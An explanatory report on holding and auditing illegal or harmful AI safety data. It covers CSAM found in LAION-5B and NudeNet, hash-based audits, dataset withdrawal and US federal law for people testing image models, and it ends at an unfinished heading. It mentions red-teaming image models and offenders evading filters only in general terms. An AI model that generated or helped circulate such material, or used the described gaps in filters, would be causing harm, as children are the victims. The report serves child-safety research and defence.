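# Storing, sharing and auditing AI safety data that is illegal or harmful to hold

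## Why is some safety evaluation data dangerous or illegal to hold?

Safety evaluation means testing an AI system, usually before release, to learn what harm it could do or help someone do. Most of this work uses ordinary data, such as lists of questions, folders of pictures and records of model outputs. For a few harms, the data itself is dangerous. Abuse images, some extremist material and some information about weapons are either illegal to possess, restricted to certain people, or legal to hold but risky to spread. A tester may have to collect such material or create more of it to find out what a model can do.

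A developer can test whether a new image model can make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by asking it for some. CSAM means images or video that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, though the exact legal definition varies by country. If the model complies, the test has created new CSAM, which is a crime in most countries. If it refuses, the developer has learned only how it responds to that one prompt. Creating CSAM also does harm even if nobody shares it, whereas most synthetic media does harm when it is shared, as the Stanford researchers Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt point out in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

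Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wrote in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, found that some developers report testing on harmless stand-ins and others report skipping the test. Britain has since passed a law that lets the government authorise organisations to test directly. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reports that this scheme was not yet running in November 2026 and that the United States has no similar scheme.

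Inspecting the training data instead of testing the model helps, but it does not show whether the model can produce illegal images, because image models combine things they learnt separately. Kale and colleagues trained small models on pictures of blonde people without glasses and of people with glasses who were not blonde. The models then produced pictures of blonde people in glasses. A model trained on adult pornography and innocent pictures of children might likewise produce sexual images of children, even if its training set contained no illegal images.

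### Three kinds of material

CSAM is the clearest example of material that is illegal to possess. Kale and colleagues describe it as the only media that US law forbids people to create, possess or distribute. Good intentions and secure storage do not make possession legal unless the law exempts the holder.

Other material is lawful only for some people or purposes. For example, a hospital may hold a patient's medical records, but US health-privacy law limits who else may see them, and a stranger with a copy could be in legal trouble. Holding such material requires permission, which institutions have long experience of granting.

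Some material is legal to hold but could help someone do harm. AI companies build collections of malware, some of it written by AI, to train their models to recognise and refuse requests for malware. Kale and colleagues note that companies may legally write these examples and train on them. The danger is a leak, because anyone who obtains working malware can use it.

Whether an item is illegal to hold depends on the country. Possessing a manual on how to make CSAM is a crime in England and Wales, while US federal law on CSAM covers images and has no offence for the manual. The status of a collection that everyone had taken for lawful can also change when somebody finds one illegal file in it.

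### The basic tools

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or produce forbidden output so that its developer can find and fix the weaknesses. People write the prompts, or software writes them in bulk.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of fingerprints of known material, so nobody has to look at the file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records roughly how a picture looks, so it still matches after resizing or light editing, but it sometimes matches an innocent picture that looks similar. The British government's *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice for user-to-user services*, which deal with intimate images of adults, favour perceptual hashing and allow cryptographic hashing for video only where a platform's hash set leaves no other option.

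The lists come from hotlines, which receive reports of abuse images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the American one. Its analysts review a file at least three times before listing its hash, and at the end of 2025 it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The British hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), reports in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* that its own list has over 3 million hashes.

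A list of known images can't include one that a model has just made. To detect new images, a company needs a classifier, a program that has learnt from examples to estimate whether a file belongs to some category. Classifiers make mistakes, and somebody has to supply the examples. Demand for classifiers is about to grow in Britain. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) describes rules that will require large platforms to search publicly shared content for CSAM that nobody has fingerprinted, starting in February 2027 if Parliament approves.

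A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small add-on file that changes what a large model is specialised to produce. It adjusts a limited part of the model's weights, the numbers the model learnt in training. Artists use adapters to produce a consistent style. Adapters cost little to make and are distributed separately from the model, so a model that passed all of its developer's tests can behave quite differently after someone else attaches one. Mai and colleagues cite a count of 35,000 variants on public platforms that could produce intimate images of people without their consent.

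### Which data carries the risk

The best-known problem is with training data, which can contain illegal material because developers collect it by copying large parts of the web. 404 Media reported that the organisation behind LAION-5B, a huge set of images used to train Stable Diffusion, withdrew the collection after Stanford researchers found suspected CSAM in it. Datasets used to train classifiers carry at least as much risk, because a classifier that detects explicit images has to be trained on them.

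Red-team prompts are often lawful text, but a list of those that got past a safeguard is as useful to an offender as to the engineer who must repair it. If a test succeeds, the model's output may itself be harmful or illegal to hold. A company can also acquire CSAM without testing anything, because the files users upload end up on its machines and in its logs. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* records more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of users who uploaded a file with a text prompt in an attempt to generate CSAM, and more than 145,000 reports of users who put an existing CSAM file into an AI tool with no prompt.

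Developers publish standard test sets, called benchmarks, so that anyone can compare models. No such benchmark exists for CSAM, because nobody could lawfully download it. Researchers may also withhold data about harmless pictures. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Cretu and colleagues marked which faces in a public image collection belonged to children, to measure how well software finds them. They did not release the marked set, so that offenders could not use it to check their own work.

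Model weights are the hardest case. American and British guidance treats data that a computer can convert into an image as equivalent to the image. That rule was meant for formats like zip files, where the stored data corresponds exactly to one picture. Weights hold patterns drawn from millions of pictures, and Mai and colleagues think their legal status depends on whether anyone can extract a particular picture from them. One experiment they cite tested the 350,000 most often duplicated training images and recovered 109 near copies, which suggests that extraction is possible but uncommon. Researchers have tested LoRA adapters much less. If a court did treat weights as images, existing possession offences could apply to anyone who had downloaded the model.

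Releasing a model's weights may create a separate liability. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, argues that anyone responsible for a model, including an individual researcher, can face charges over CSAM that users make with it. Terms of use that forbid this do not protect the provider and can even be evidence that the provider foresaw the risk. Hosting the model outside Germany does not guarantee protection either.

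### One dataset from collection to destruction

NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers used to build software for detecting nudity. It was meant for content moderation. Its history shows that a useful research dataset can become illegal to own without its owners noticing.

The dataset's images came from social media, image hosts and adult websites, and anyone who gathers images that way also collects any illegal ones posted there. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that nearly 680 of the images, about one in a thousand, were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful images of minors. More than 120 showed victims whom the charity or others had already identified.

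Storing illegal data puts a person at risk even if they don't know what the data contains. Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, put an AI dataset on his Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Google suspended his accounts. According to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*, he reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he still could not get back into his accounts for months.

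Sharing a dataset increases the number of people who hold it. The dataset had been on an academic file-sharing site since June 2019. The Canadian charity found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The charity looked more closely at 50 of these works and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model.

An audit can miss things. The Canadian team used image matching and then manual review, but did not search for previously unseen abuse images, so its figure is a minimum. Audits can also flag too much. Amazon (2026), in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, said that in 2025 it had flagged 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM in public web data before training its models. It removed them all and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376, or about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest.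 It had deliberately set a loose matching threshold to avoid missing anything.

Amazon filed the reports with NCMEC under the heading "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the press and lawmakers took them for large numbers of AI-made abuse images. Amazon says none of the material was AI-generated. NCMEC received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, of which about 1.1 million came from Amazon, and it could not act on any of Amazon's.

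Publishing a paper can also lead readers to a harmful dataset it names or help offenders evade a detector it describes. In computer security, researchers privately warn whoever can fix a flaw and delay publishing until it is fixed. Mai and colleagues doubt that this practice would work for misuse of generative AI, because no central body coordinates such warnings and the party to be warned may be a "nudify" service, which digitally removes clothes from people in photographs for money and would use the warning to evade detection.

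Illegal data is difficult to destroy completely. The Canadian charity sent the file-sharing site a removal notice, and the images it had identified are gone from the site, but the notice did not remove copies downloaded over six years. A company in the United States cannot simply delete the CSAM it finds, because the law requires it to report and retain the material. Deleting the images also does not change classifiers already trained on them. Retraining from scratch on clean data is the thorough remedy, but it can be too expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods try to remove the images' influence from a trained model, but they give only a probability that this has worked.

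### Four constraints

Kale and colleagues argue that ordinary AI safety methods rest on assumptions that do not hold for child safety because of four constraints.

Researchers cannot hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to study it, and privacy law protects even innocent pictures of children. For one experiment, Cretu and colleagues collected lawful photographs of a celebrity child from public social media profiles. They believed at the time that this was acceptable, but later wrote that they would ideally have asked both the child and the parent.

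Developers in the United States cannot legally red-team a model for CSAM by prompting it to produce the material, because deliberately generating CSAM is illegal. The same prohibition rules out some apparent alternatives, such as current techniques for finding out whether a model has memorised an abuse image, which prompt the model to reproduce it. Whether a test can avoid images altogether is a separate research question.

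Offenders adapt and work together to get past safeguards. A filter that stops nearly everything is still not good enough, because a single output is a crime and can hurt a particular child. Developers disclose little about their defences. Kale and colleagues looked at the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators and found that only OpenAI reported any evaluation for CSAM, for its two Sora models. Five of the generators had no such documentation. Some of these companies may well have safeguards that they do not describe, but outsiders cannot tell.

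Finally, moderators, police officers and data labellers can suffer lasting trauma from looking at this material. Software can do part of the work and blur the images people still have to review, but image models are especially easy to fool with unusual prompts, and people are still needed to find those prompts.

These constraints are harder to work within because the law allows different organizations to do different parts of the work. In the American system that Kale and colleagues describe, AI developers have the technical skill and can use hashes of CSAM, but they are generally not allowed to open the files. Hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM and train detectors on it, but not to test whether a model can generate it. Police are allowed to do all of this, but they may lack the money or expertise.

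Kale and colleagues argue that the legal limits on child safety work sometimes call for new techniques, not just the usual methods applied with more care. They accept that filtering, adversarial testing and monitoring matter just as much for disinformation or extremist content. They seem clearly right about evaluation, since a malware tester can write and run malware, and a hospital's researchers break no law by producing a fictional patient record. The case that child safety faces unusual adversaries is weaker, because people who defend computers also face opponents who learn.

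## What happened when abuse images were found in LAION-5B?

In March 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, which had about 5.85 billion entries and was then the largest openly available dataset for training image models. In December 2023 David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that some of the entries linked to CSAM, and LAION withdrew the whole dataset. It published a cleaned version eight months later. This is one of the best-documented cases of illegal training data, mainly because outsiders could inspect the dataset.

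### A list of links

LAION-5B listed the web addresses of images but did not contain the images themselves. Each entry also gave a caption, the image's dimensions and a few scores, including an estimate of how likely the image was to be sexually explicit. LAION took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It kept an address and its caption if CLIP, a model that compares images with text, rated the image and caption as a match.

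In the datasheet for *LAION-5B* (2022), a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, LAION stated that it did not save the images. Anyone who wanted to train a model on the images had to download them from the original websites. LAION supplied a tool for this and estimated that ten machines could finish the download in a week.

People who said they "had LAION-5B" could therefore mean different things. LAION and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, distributed text. A laboratory that had run the download tool held billions of image files, including any illegal ones that were still online at the time. Two laboratories that ran it a year apart would hold different images, because some web links stop working.

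A developer can handle an illegal image briefly without keeping or sharing it. LAION distributed only links, as it stressed when the news broke (LAION, 2023). But its software had to fetch the images to compare them with their captions, and LAION also needed the files to compute its hashes in early 2023.

The legal status of the links was also unclear, and nobody had settled how American possession law applied to a web address. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quoted a 2021 chat message in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, guessed that distributing a link to an abuse image "can be deemed illegal". He wrote that LAION had tried to remove such links but could not guarantee that it had found them all.

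LAION had filtered the dataset by using CLIP to find pictures that matched a list of unwanted keywords. Thiel thought some of the keywords were sensible but others were useless, because they named legal concepts that an image model is unlikely to recognise. LAION also kept a lot of explicit and disturbing material, tagged with warnings, so that safety researchers could study it. It had consulted a university ethics office, which replied that the work needed no review because the data was public and LAION did not intervene with the people in it. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, found no serious ethical issues.

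There was at least one public warning, in August 2022, when someone reported an entry on Hugging Face whose caption suggested child abuse. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

### How the Stanford study worked

Thiel began work in about September 2023, after the AI researcher Alex Champandard told him about another suspicious caption. He could not check by downloading the pictures and looking at them, because most American institutions may not view CSAM even to verify it. He described his alternative to Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023).

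The Stanford team's main tool was PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service. The team sent it each image's web address, and Microsoft's computers fetched the image and compared its fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so the team never had to download the file. But the service accepted about five requests a second by default, and at that rate checking the full dataset would have taken 37 years. The team therefore started with the entries most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and LAION's scores for explicit content. A small first sample produced no matches, but later samples did.

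The team sent the URLs of matching images to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff can legally view them. The staff confirmed that some were CSAM and set aside those in which they could not judge the person's age. They could also reject false matches.

This confirmation mattered for the next step as well as for the final count. CLIP represents each picture as a long list of numbers, and pictures of similar things get similar numbers. The team could therefore find the entries closest to each confirmed image and send those to PhotoDNA in turn. If a match had been false and the starting image had really shown a toaster, to use Thiel's example, the search would have returned the wrong pictures.

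MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the dataset. PhotoDNA first found 27 matches. The neighbours of those images included 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, bringing the total to 115 after one round. The 88 were copies of 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

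To look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued, the team ran unmatched pictures through a classifier made by Thorn and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre. The team came closest to handling the material in this step, because a classifier has to process the picture itself, and used a temporary cloud system for it. Finally, NCMEC gave the team access to a database of cryptographic hashes to compare with those already recorded in the dataset. This method works even if the image is no longer online.

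According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the image URLs to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre so that the images could be removed. The study shows that an outsider can audit a huge dataset for illegal images if someone else is permitted to view the results.

### What 3,226 and 1,008 count

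In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in LAION-5B, of which outside parties had validated 1,008. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed but not ruled out, because the Canadian Centre checked matches only where it could. The suspected instances make up about one in 1.8 million entries in the dataset.

Thiel called his result a significant undercount because the industry's hash lists are incomplete, many of the images had gone offline, and he had no access to the pictures LAION had originally processed. Another reason was that he chose which images to check partly by LAION's scores for explicit content, which are not fully accurate.

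About 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, and Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than most, so a model trained in 2022 may have learnt from pictures that nobody could retrieve in late 2023. Thiel told Hendrix that the true figure was probably 30 to 50% higher than what his team could analyse, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what they had found. The first estimate follows from the dead links, but the second is a guess, partly because so many pictures showed people whose age nobody could determine.

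The dataset also contained intimate pictures of adults that somebody had probably published without their consent. The study did not count those.

Many of the matching images were on mainstream platforms that scan for CSAM. According to Thiel, this is because platforms usually scan pictures only at upload, so a picture stays up if it was uploaded before scanning began or before a hotline listed it. He recommended that platforms also scan the pictures they already host.

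The images' effect on the models is less clear. Thiel thought that the images probably had some influence, but he did not claim that they were the main reason Stable Diffusion could produce CSAM, since a model can combine things it has learnt separately. He worried most about repeated copies, because a model trained on one picture many times is more likely to reproduce the person in it. The harm to victims does not depend on how much the images affected the models. Lloyd Richardson, the Canadian Centre's director of technology, told 404 Media that an offender could use old abuse images of someone who is now an adult to make new ones.

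### The withdrawal

LAION took down LAION-5B and its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION urged everybody with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required immediate deletion of the CSAM data.

LAION had learnt of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication. LAION (2024) later complained that Stanford had known for weeks or months, and that standard security practice is to warn the responsible organisation first. Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION and said that the report was not meant as a "gotcha".

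LAION is right that advance notice would have let it remove the dataset before news reports publicized what was in it. But nobody could have recalled the existing copies without publicity, and the one earlier warning on Hugging Face had gone seven months without an answer.

The parties also disagreed about who should have checked the data. Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, told the Associated Press that it was "incumbent on" LAION to scan and filter what it took, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel agreed that LAION could have done much better, and said a child-safety organisation could have helped it remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the dataset. He also blamed the people who trained the first models for using the entries that LAION's software had marked as probably explicit.

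### Re-LAION-5B

LAION first hoped to finish its review in January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*. LAION released the new version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August. The IWF, the Canadian Centre and Thiel worked with LAION and supplied hashes.

In early 2023, LAION had computed hashes of the images in LAION-5B to guard against an attack in which somebody buys an expired web address and puts a different picture there. It could therefore compare those stored hashes with the hotlines' lists without opening any links.

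| Who supplied the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports 2,236 links, presumably because the lists overlap. It removed all of them. It also removed 399 links supplied by Human Rights Watch to pictures that might reveal private information about children. Those pictures were legal, and LAION could confirm the privacy problem in only some of them.

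LAION then made two versions. For "Re-LAION-5B research", it deleted about 65 million more entries, or 1.1% of the dataset, that had both a very high score for explicit content and suspicious words in the caption. For "Re-LAION-5B research-safe", it also deleted most of the explicit material, about 176 million entries. Users of either version must state their affiliation and agree to conditions. LAION advises against using the data in industry.

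LAION found 2,236 links, while Stanford had validated 1,008. LAION attributes most of the difference to dead links. Stanford counted images that were still online in December 2023, whereas stored hashes also match images that have since gone offline. LAION therefore calls 2,236 an upper bound and suggests that around 1,228 of the links are dead.

Dead links probably explain part of the gap. But Thiel's hashes alone produced 1,714 matches, about 700 more than the number of images Stanford had validated. Some of LAION's extra links therefore likely point to images that Stanford had suspected but nobody had confirmed.

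The phrase "upper bound" is also too strong. LAION matched cryptographic hashes, so it would have missed altered copies and images that the hotlines had never catalogued. The figure of 2,236 is an upper limit only on the number of live links to exact copies of catalogued images. Contrary to LAION's claim, it cannot refute suggestions that the dataset held many thousands of abuse images.

The table shows that hash lists from hotlines can miss many of the links to abuse images in a dataset. LAION sensibly recommends that laboratories obtain these lists, but the two hotlines' lists, with more than 16 million hashes, account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. A laboratory that used only the IWF's list would have found 18. Nearly half of the links came only from the short list that Thiel had built by searching this particular dataset with perceptual hashes and a classifier.

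### Does comparing the two lists expose the links?

Removing illegal entries from a public list reveals them to anyone who kept the old list and compares it with the new one. The software that hosts such datasets also keeps a log of changes. Thiel had begun the project hoping to find and delete the bad links, but he realized that simply deleting them would publish a directory of abuse images, and he was unsure whether that would be legal. By December 2023, he thought that sites should stop hosting the LAION datasets.

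LAION removed lawful links along with the illegal ones to hide which were illegal. Comparing the old list with the research version gives tens of millions of missing entries, of which 2,236, or about one in 29,000, matched a hash, and many of those links are dead. LAION concludes that the comparison is safe to run and share, and encourages laboratories to use it to clean their old copies without downloading the new dataset.

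This is much better than deleting only the illegal entries. Someone with both lists still knows more than someone with only the old one, though, and LAION argued that the method was safe but did not test it. LAION lost only a small share of its billions of entries. The owner of a small dataset could not hide a few hundred illegal files this way without losing most of the collection.

LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5.53 billion pairs, about 300 million fewer than the original. This is a much larger cut than either percentage implies.

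### Copies and models already in circulation

LAION could withdraw its own files but could not recall other people's copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that no central authority hosts the data behind an open dataset. Thiel described people who held old copies as being in a legally "weird area". The relevant laws are written for people who meant to have the images, and barely address a thousand of them scattered among nearly six billion files. He knew of no one who could say for certain where those people stood legally.

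Thiel was more worried about the trained models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on a broad selection of LAION-5B, including explicit pictures, and hobbyists had built thousands of variants on it, many designed to produce pornography. In his report, he called on sites to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless somebody had added safety measures. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power used to train version 1.5, replied that another company, Runway, had released it, and that Stability's own models had been trained on a filtered subset. Google said it had used LAION-400M for one research model, an early version of its image generator Imagen, which it never released.

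Little changed for eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) cited a count of more than six million downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in one month. Runway removed the model from the site on 29 August 2024, one day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that a Berkeley researcher, David Evan Harris, had asked Runway about the model days earlier. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old models.

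The model remained available on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. People who had already downloaded the model still had it. The cleaned dataset can help people who train new models, but it does not change models that have already been trained.

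American regulators can require companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. By late 2023 the Federal Trade Commission had done so in five cases, two of which concerned children's privacy. Deletion works when one company controls the model, but it would not do much about weights that millions of people have downloaded.

### NudeNet and the developer who reported it

NudeNet, the collection of pictures for training nudity detectors, had a far higher concentration of illegal material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection flagged about one file in a thousand, more than a thousand times the rate Stanford found in LAION-5B, although the methods differed. A higher rate is not surprising, because NudeNet's makers sought out explicit pictures while LAION gathered pictures of everything. NudeNet consisted of image files, so everyone who downloaded it immediately held the illegal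 ones.

The discovery began with Mark Russo, the app developer whom Google suspended. According to 404 Media, he was building a nudity detector that runs entirely on the user's phone, so that private pictures stay private. He had chosen NudeNet to measure the detector's accuracy because he thought it was a respected research dataset. With the suspension on 31 July 2025, he lost his email account of 14 years and the services his apps ran on.

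Russo appealed the same day and explained where the pictures had come from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also reported the dataset to NCMEC and to the Canadian Centre. Google restored his account only after 404 Media asked about it. The company said its scanner had correctly flagged the images, but that its reviewers should have recognised the upload as non-malicious.

Researchers had used NudeNet widely for years, but Russo is the only user known to have reported it. His experience would not encourage others to do the same. Someone who finds illegal material in a dataset has almost always been holding it, and a company that scans uploads cannot easily tell an honest researcher from an offender who claims to be one.

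The Canadian Centre recommended that anyone who distributes a dataset check it with an organisation able to verify images and give users a way to report what they find. It also asked university ethics boards to question researchers about the source of their data. The ethics office that LAION consulted had treated public availability as a reason not to review the work, even though the risk with pictures scraped from the web comes from their public availability.

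Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who helped create PhotoDNA, raised a further objection in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, 404 Media's first article on NudeNet. He said the victims had almost certainly not agreed to the use of their pictures for training, and that a noble purpose did not justify it. His objection would still apply if the law gave researchers complete immunity.

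### Later finds in company training data

AI companies now look for CSAM before they train. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that over the previous year many more companies had asked for help cleaning datasets, including "some of the biggest players". His comments appear in *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), The Star's reprint of Bloomberg's investigation. Google and OpenAI said they had found potential CSAM in training data and reported it. Meta said it scans for CSAM but would not say whether it had found any. Anthropic said it scans and had not reported any from its training data.

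Amazon reported far more suspected material than any other company, though it said a high share of the matches were false. It also could not tell NCMEC where the images had come from. Its reports included neither the files nor their hashes, according to a message from NCMEC that Pfefferkorn published. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

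Amazon kept the images out of its models, unlike LAION-5B's early users. But without knowing where the images came from, NCMEC could not ask websites to remove them or help the police find victims. Stanford's reports were more useful for this because every entry in LAION-5B was a web address. The links made the dataset awkward to clean, but hotlines could use them to send removal requests. A company that wants its scans to help children, as well as its own models, needs to keep a record of where each file came from.

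Other companies' reports were more useful, though it is unclear how much they found. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful of reports" about training data, but that these had enough detail for the police to use. Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the number of such reports in 2025 at more than 12,000, excluding Amazon's. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless McNulty meant that the number was small compared with Amazon's million.

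Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was open, but nobody outside these companies can repeat their searches. He expected closed models to have the same problem to varying degrees, and worried that people would treat his findings as a fault of open datasets. He told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better filtering but came with less information about their training data.

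## What does US law allow someone testing a model for abuse imagery?

US federal law has no exemption for people who test AI models for CSAM. Someone who gets a model to produce an abuse image may have committed several federal crimes. Whether they have a defence depends on whether the image shows a real child, whether it is obscene, how many images there are and, in at least one part of the country, whether they were at home.

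### The offences

Most of the relevant crimes are in Title 18 of the federal code, which still uses the older term "child pornography". Section 2251, which covers production, punishes anyone who uses, persuades or coerces a minor to take part in sexually explicit conduct in order to make a picture of it. A first offence carries at least 15 years in prison. The crime requires a real child, so prompting a model would not normally fall under it.

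Section 2252A of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to knowingly transport, receive, distribute or possess child pornography, or to access it with intent to view it. A first offence of receiving or distributing carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Possession carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 if an image shows a child who is under 12 or has not reached puberty. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties as the completed crimes.

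The word "knowingly" protects people who don't know that a dataset contains abuse images, but it gives much less protection to a tester, who sets out to learn whether a model will produce them.

Section 2256(8) defines child pornography in three ways, and an image needs to meet only one:

- Under part (A), making the image involved a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct.
- Under part (B), the image is computer-generated and an ordinary viewer could not tell it from a picture of a real minor engaging in such conduct. Drawings and cartoons do not count.
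- Under part (C), somebody created or altered the image so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in such conduct.

Part (B) covers photorealistic pictures of children who do not exist, and part (C) covers pictures that put a real child's face on another body. Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a commentary on a 2025 ruling, notes that most federal AI cases up to then had involved altered pictures of real children.

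Section 1466A is a separate law covering obscene images of minors, whether realistic images, drawings or cartoons, even if the minor does not exist. It forbids producing such images, which matters for testers because section 2252A has no general production offence. Producing, receiving or distributing them carries 5 to 20 years in prison, the same as distribution under section 2252A.

American courts use the test from *Miller v. California* (1973) to decide what is obscene. A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, and if it also shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury usually decides, so a tester cannot be certain in advance whether an image is obscene.

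### What the First Amendment protects

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states could ban the sale of CSAM even if it was not obscene. The Court reasoned mainly that making the material abuses a child and circulating it prolongs the harm. In 1996, Congress tried to extend the same treatment to images made without a real child by banning any computer-generated picture that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

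The Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images encouraged abuse, that they sustained the market for real CSAM, and that prosecutors would struggle to tell real images from virtual ones. The Court rejected all four arguments. It found the market argument implausible because few people would risk prison by abusing real children if computer images served the same purpose.

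The decision protects sexually explicit images of minors if they are not obscene and nobody used a real child to make them. It does not protect obscene images, and it left in place the ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, which nobody had challenged in that case. Congress responded in 2003 by narrowing part (B) to images that look real and writing section 1466A, which relies on obscenity.

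Possessing obscene material at home has some legal protection. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a man merely for having obscene films in his house. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that protection to CSAM showing real children. The Court did not decide in either case whether the protection covers an obscene image of a child who does not exist.

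In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld a lower court's dismissal of a charge of possessing obscene images under section 1466A (Judge Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). Prosecutors alleged that Anderegg, a software engineer, had used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children and had sent some to a minor on Instagram. He still faces charges of producing and distributing obscene images under the same section, and of transferring obscene material to a minor.

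The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg's laptop and software had come to him through interstate commerce, according to the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned only pornography with adults, but the judges thought the ruling depended on the location, not on what the films showed.

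The government's remaining arguments were largely those that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The Supreme Court had left open the possibility that the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and the abuse of children. The government offered no such evidence in this case, and the judges looked for research on their own but called what they found inconclusive. A later case with better evidence could therefore be decided differently.

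*Anderegg* concerns only the possession at home of images that the government conceded had no link to any actual child. It does not protect anyone who makes or sends such images, and it binds federal courts in only three states. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas and six other states, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images. The two rulings do not directly conflict, because receiving an image is a different offence from having one at home.

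Lee and one of his two colleagues added a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court for guidance, since AI images are now virtually indistinguishable from photographs. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the justices to clarify the law. The usual 90-day deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case passed in late November, though the Court can grant extensions. *Anderegg* appears to have remained in force in early December 2026.

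### The two defences in the statute

Section 2252A lets a defendant argue that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. This is an affirmative defence, so the defendant has to raise it and support it with evidence. The defendant must also tell the court at least 14 days before trial that they plan to use it, and what any expert will say. The defence does not cover altered pictures of identifiable children.

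The other defence applies only to possession, and only if the defendant had fewer than three images. The defendant must have acted promptly and in good faith, either taking reasonable steps to destroy every image or reporting the matter to a law enforcement agency and giving it access to the images. They must not have kept the images or let anyone else see them. Section 1466A, in the U.S. Code (2010), has its own version of this defence with the same limit.

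This defence suits someone who opens an unexpected email attachment, but it is a poor fit for testing because testers run a model many times, keep the outputs and show them to colleagues.

### A test that yields four images

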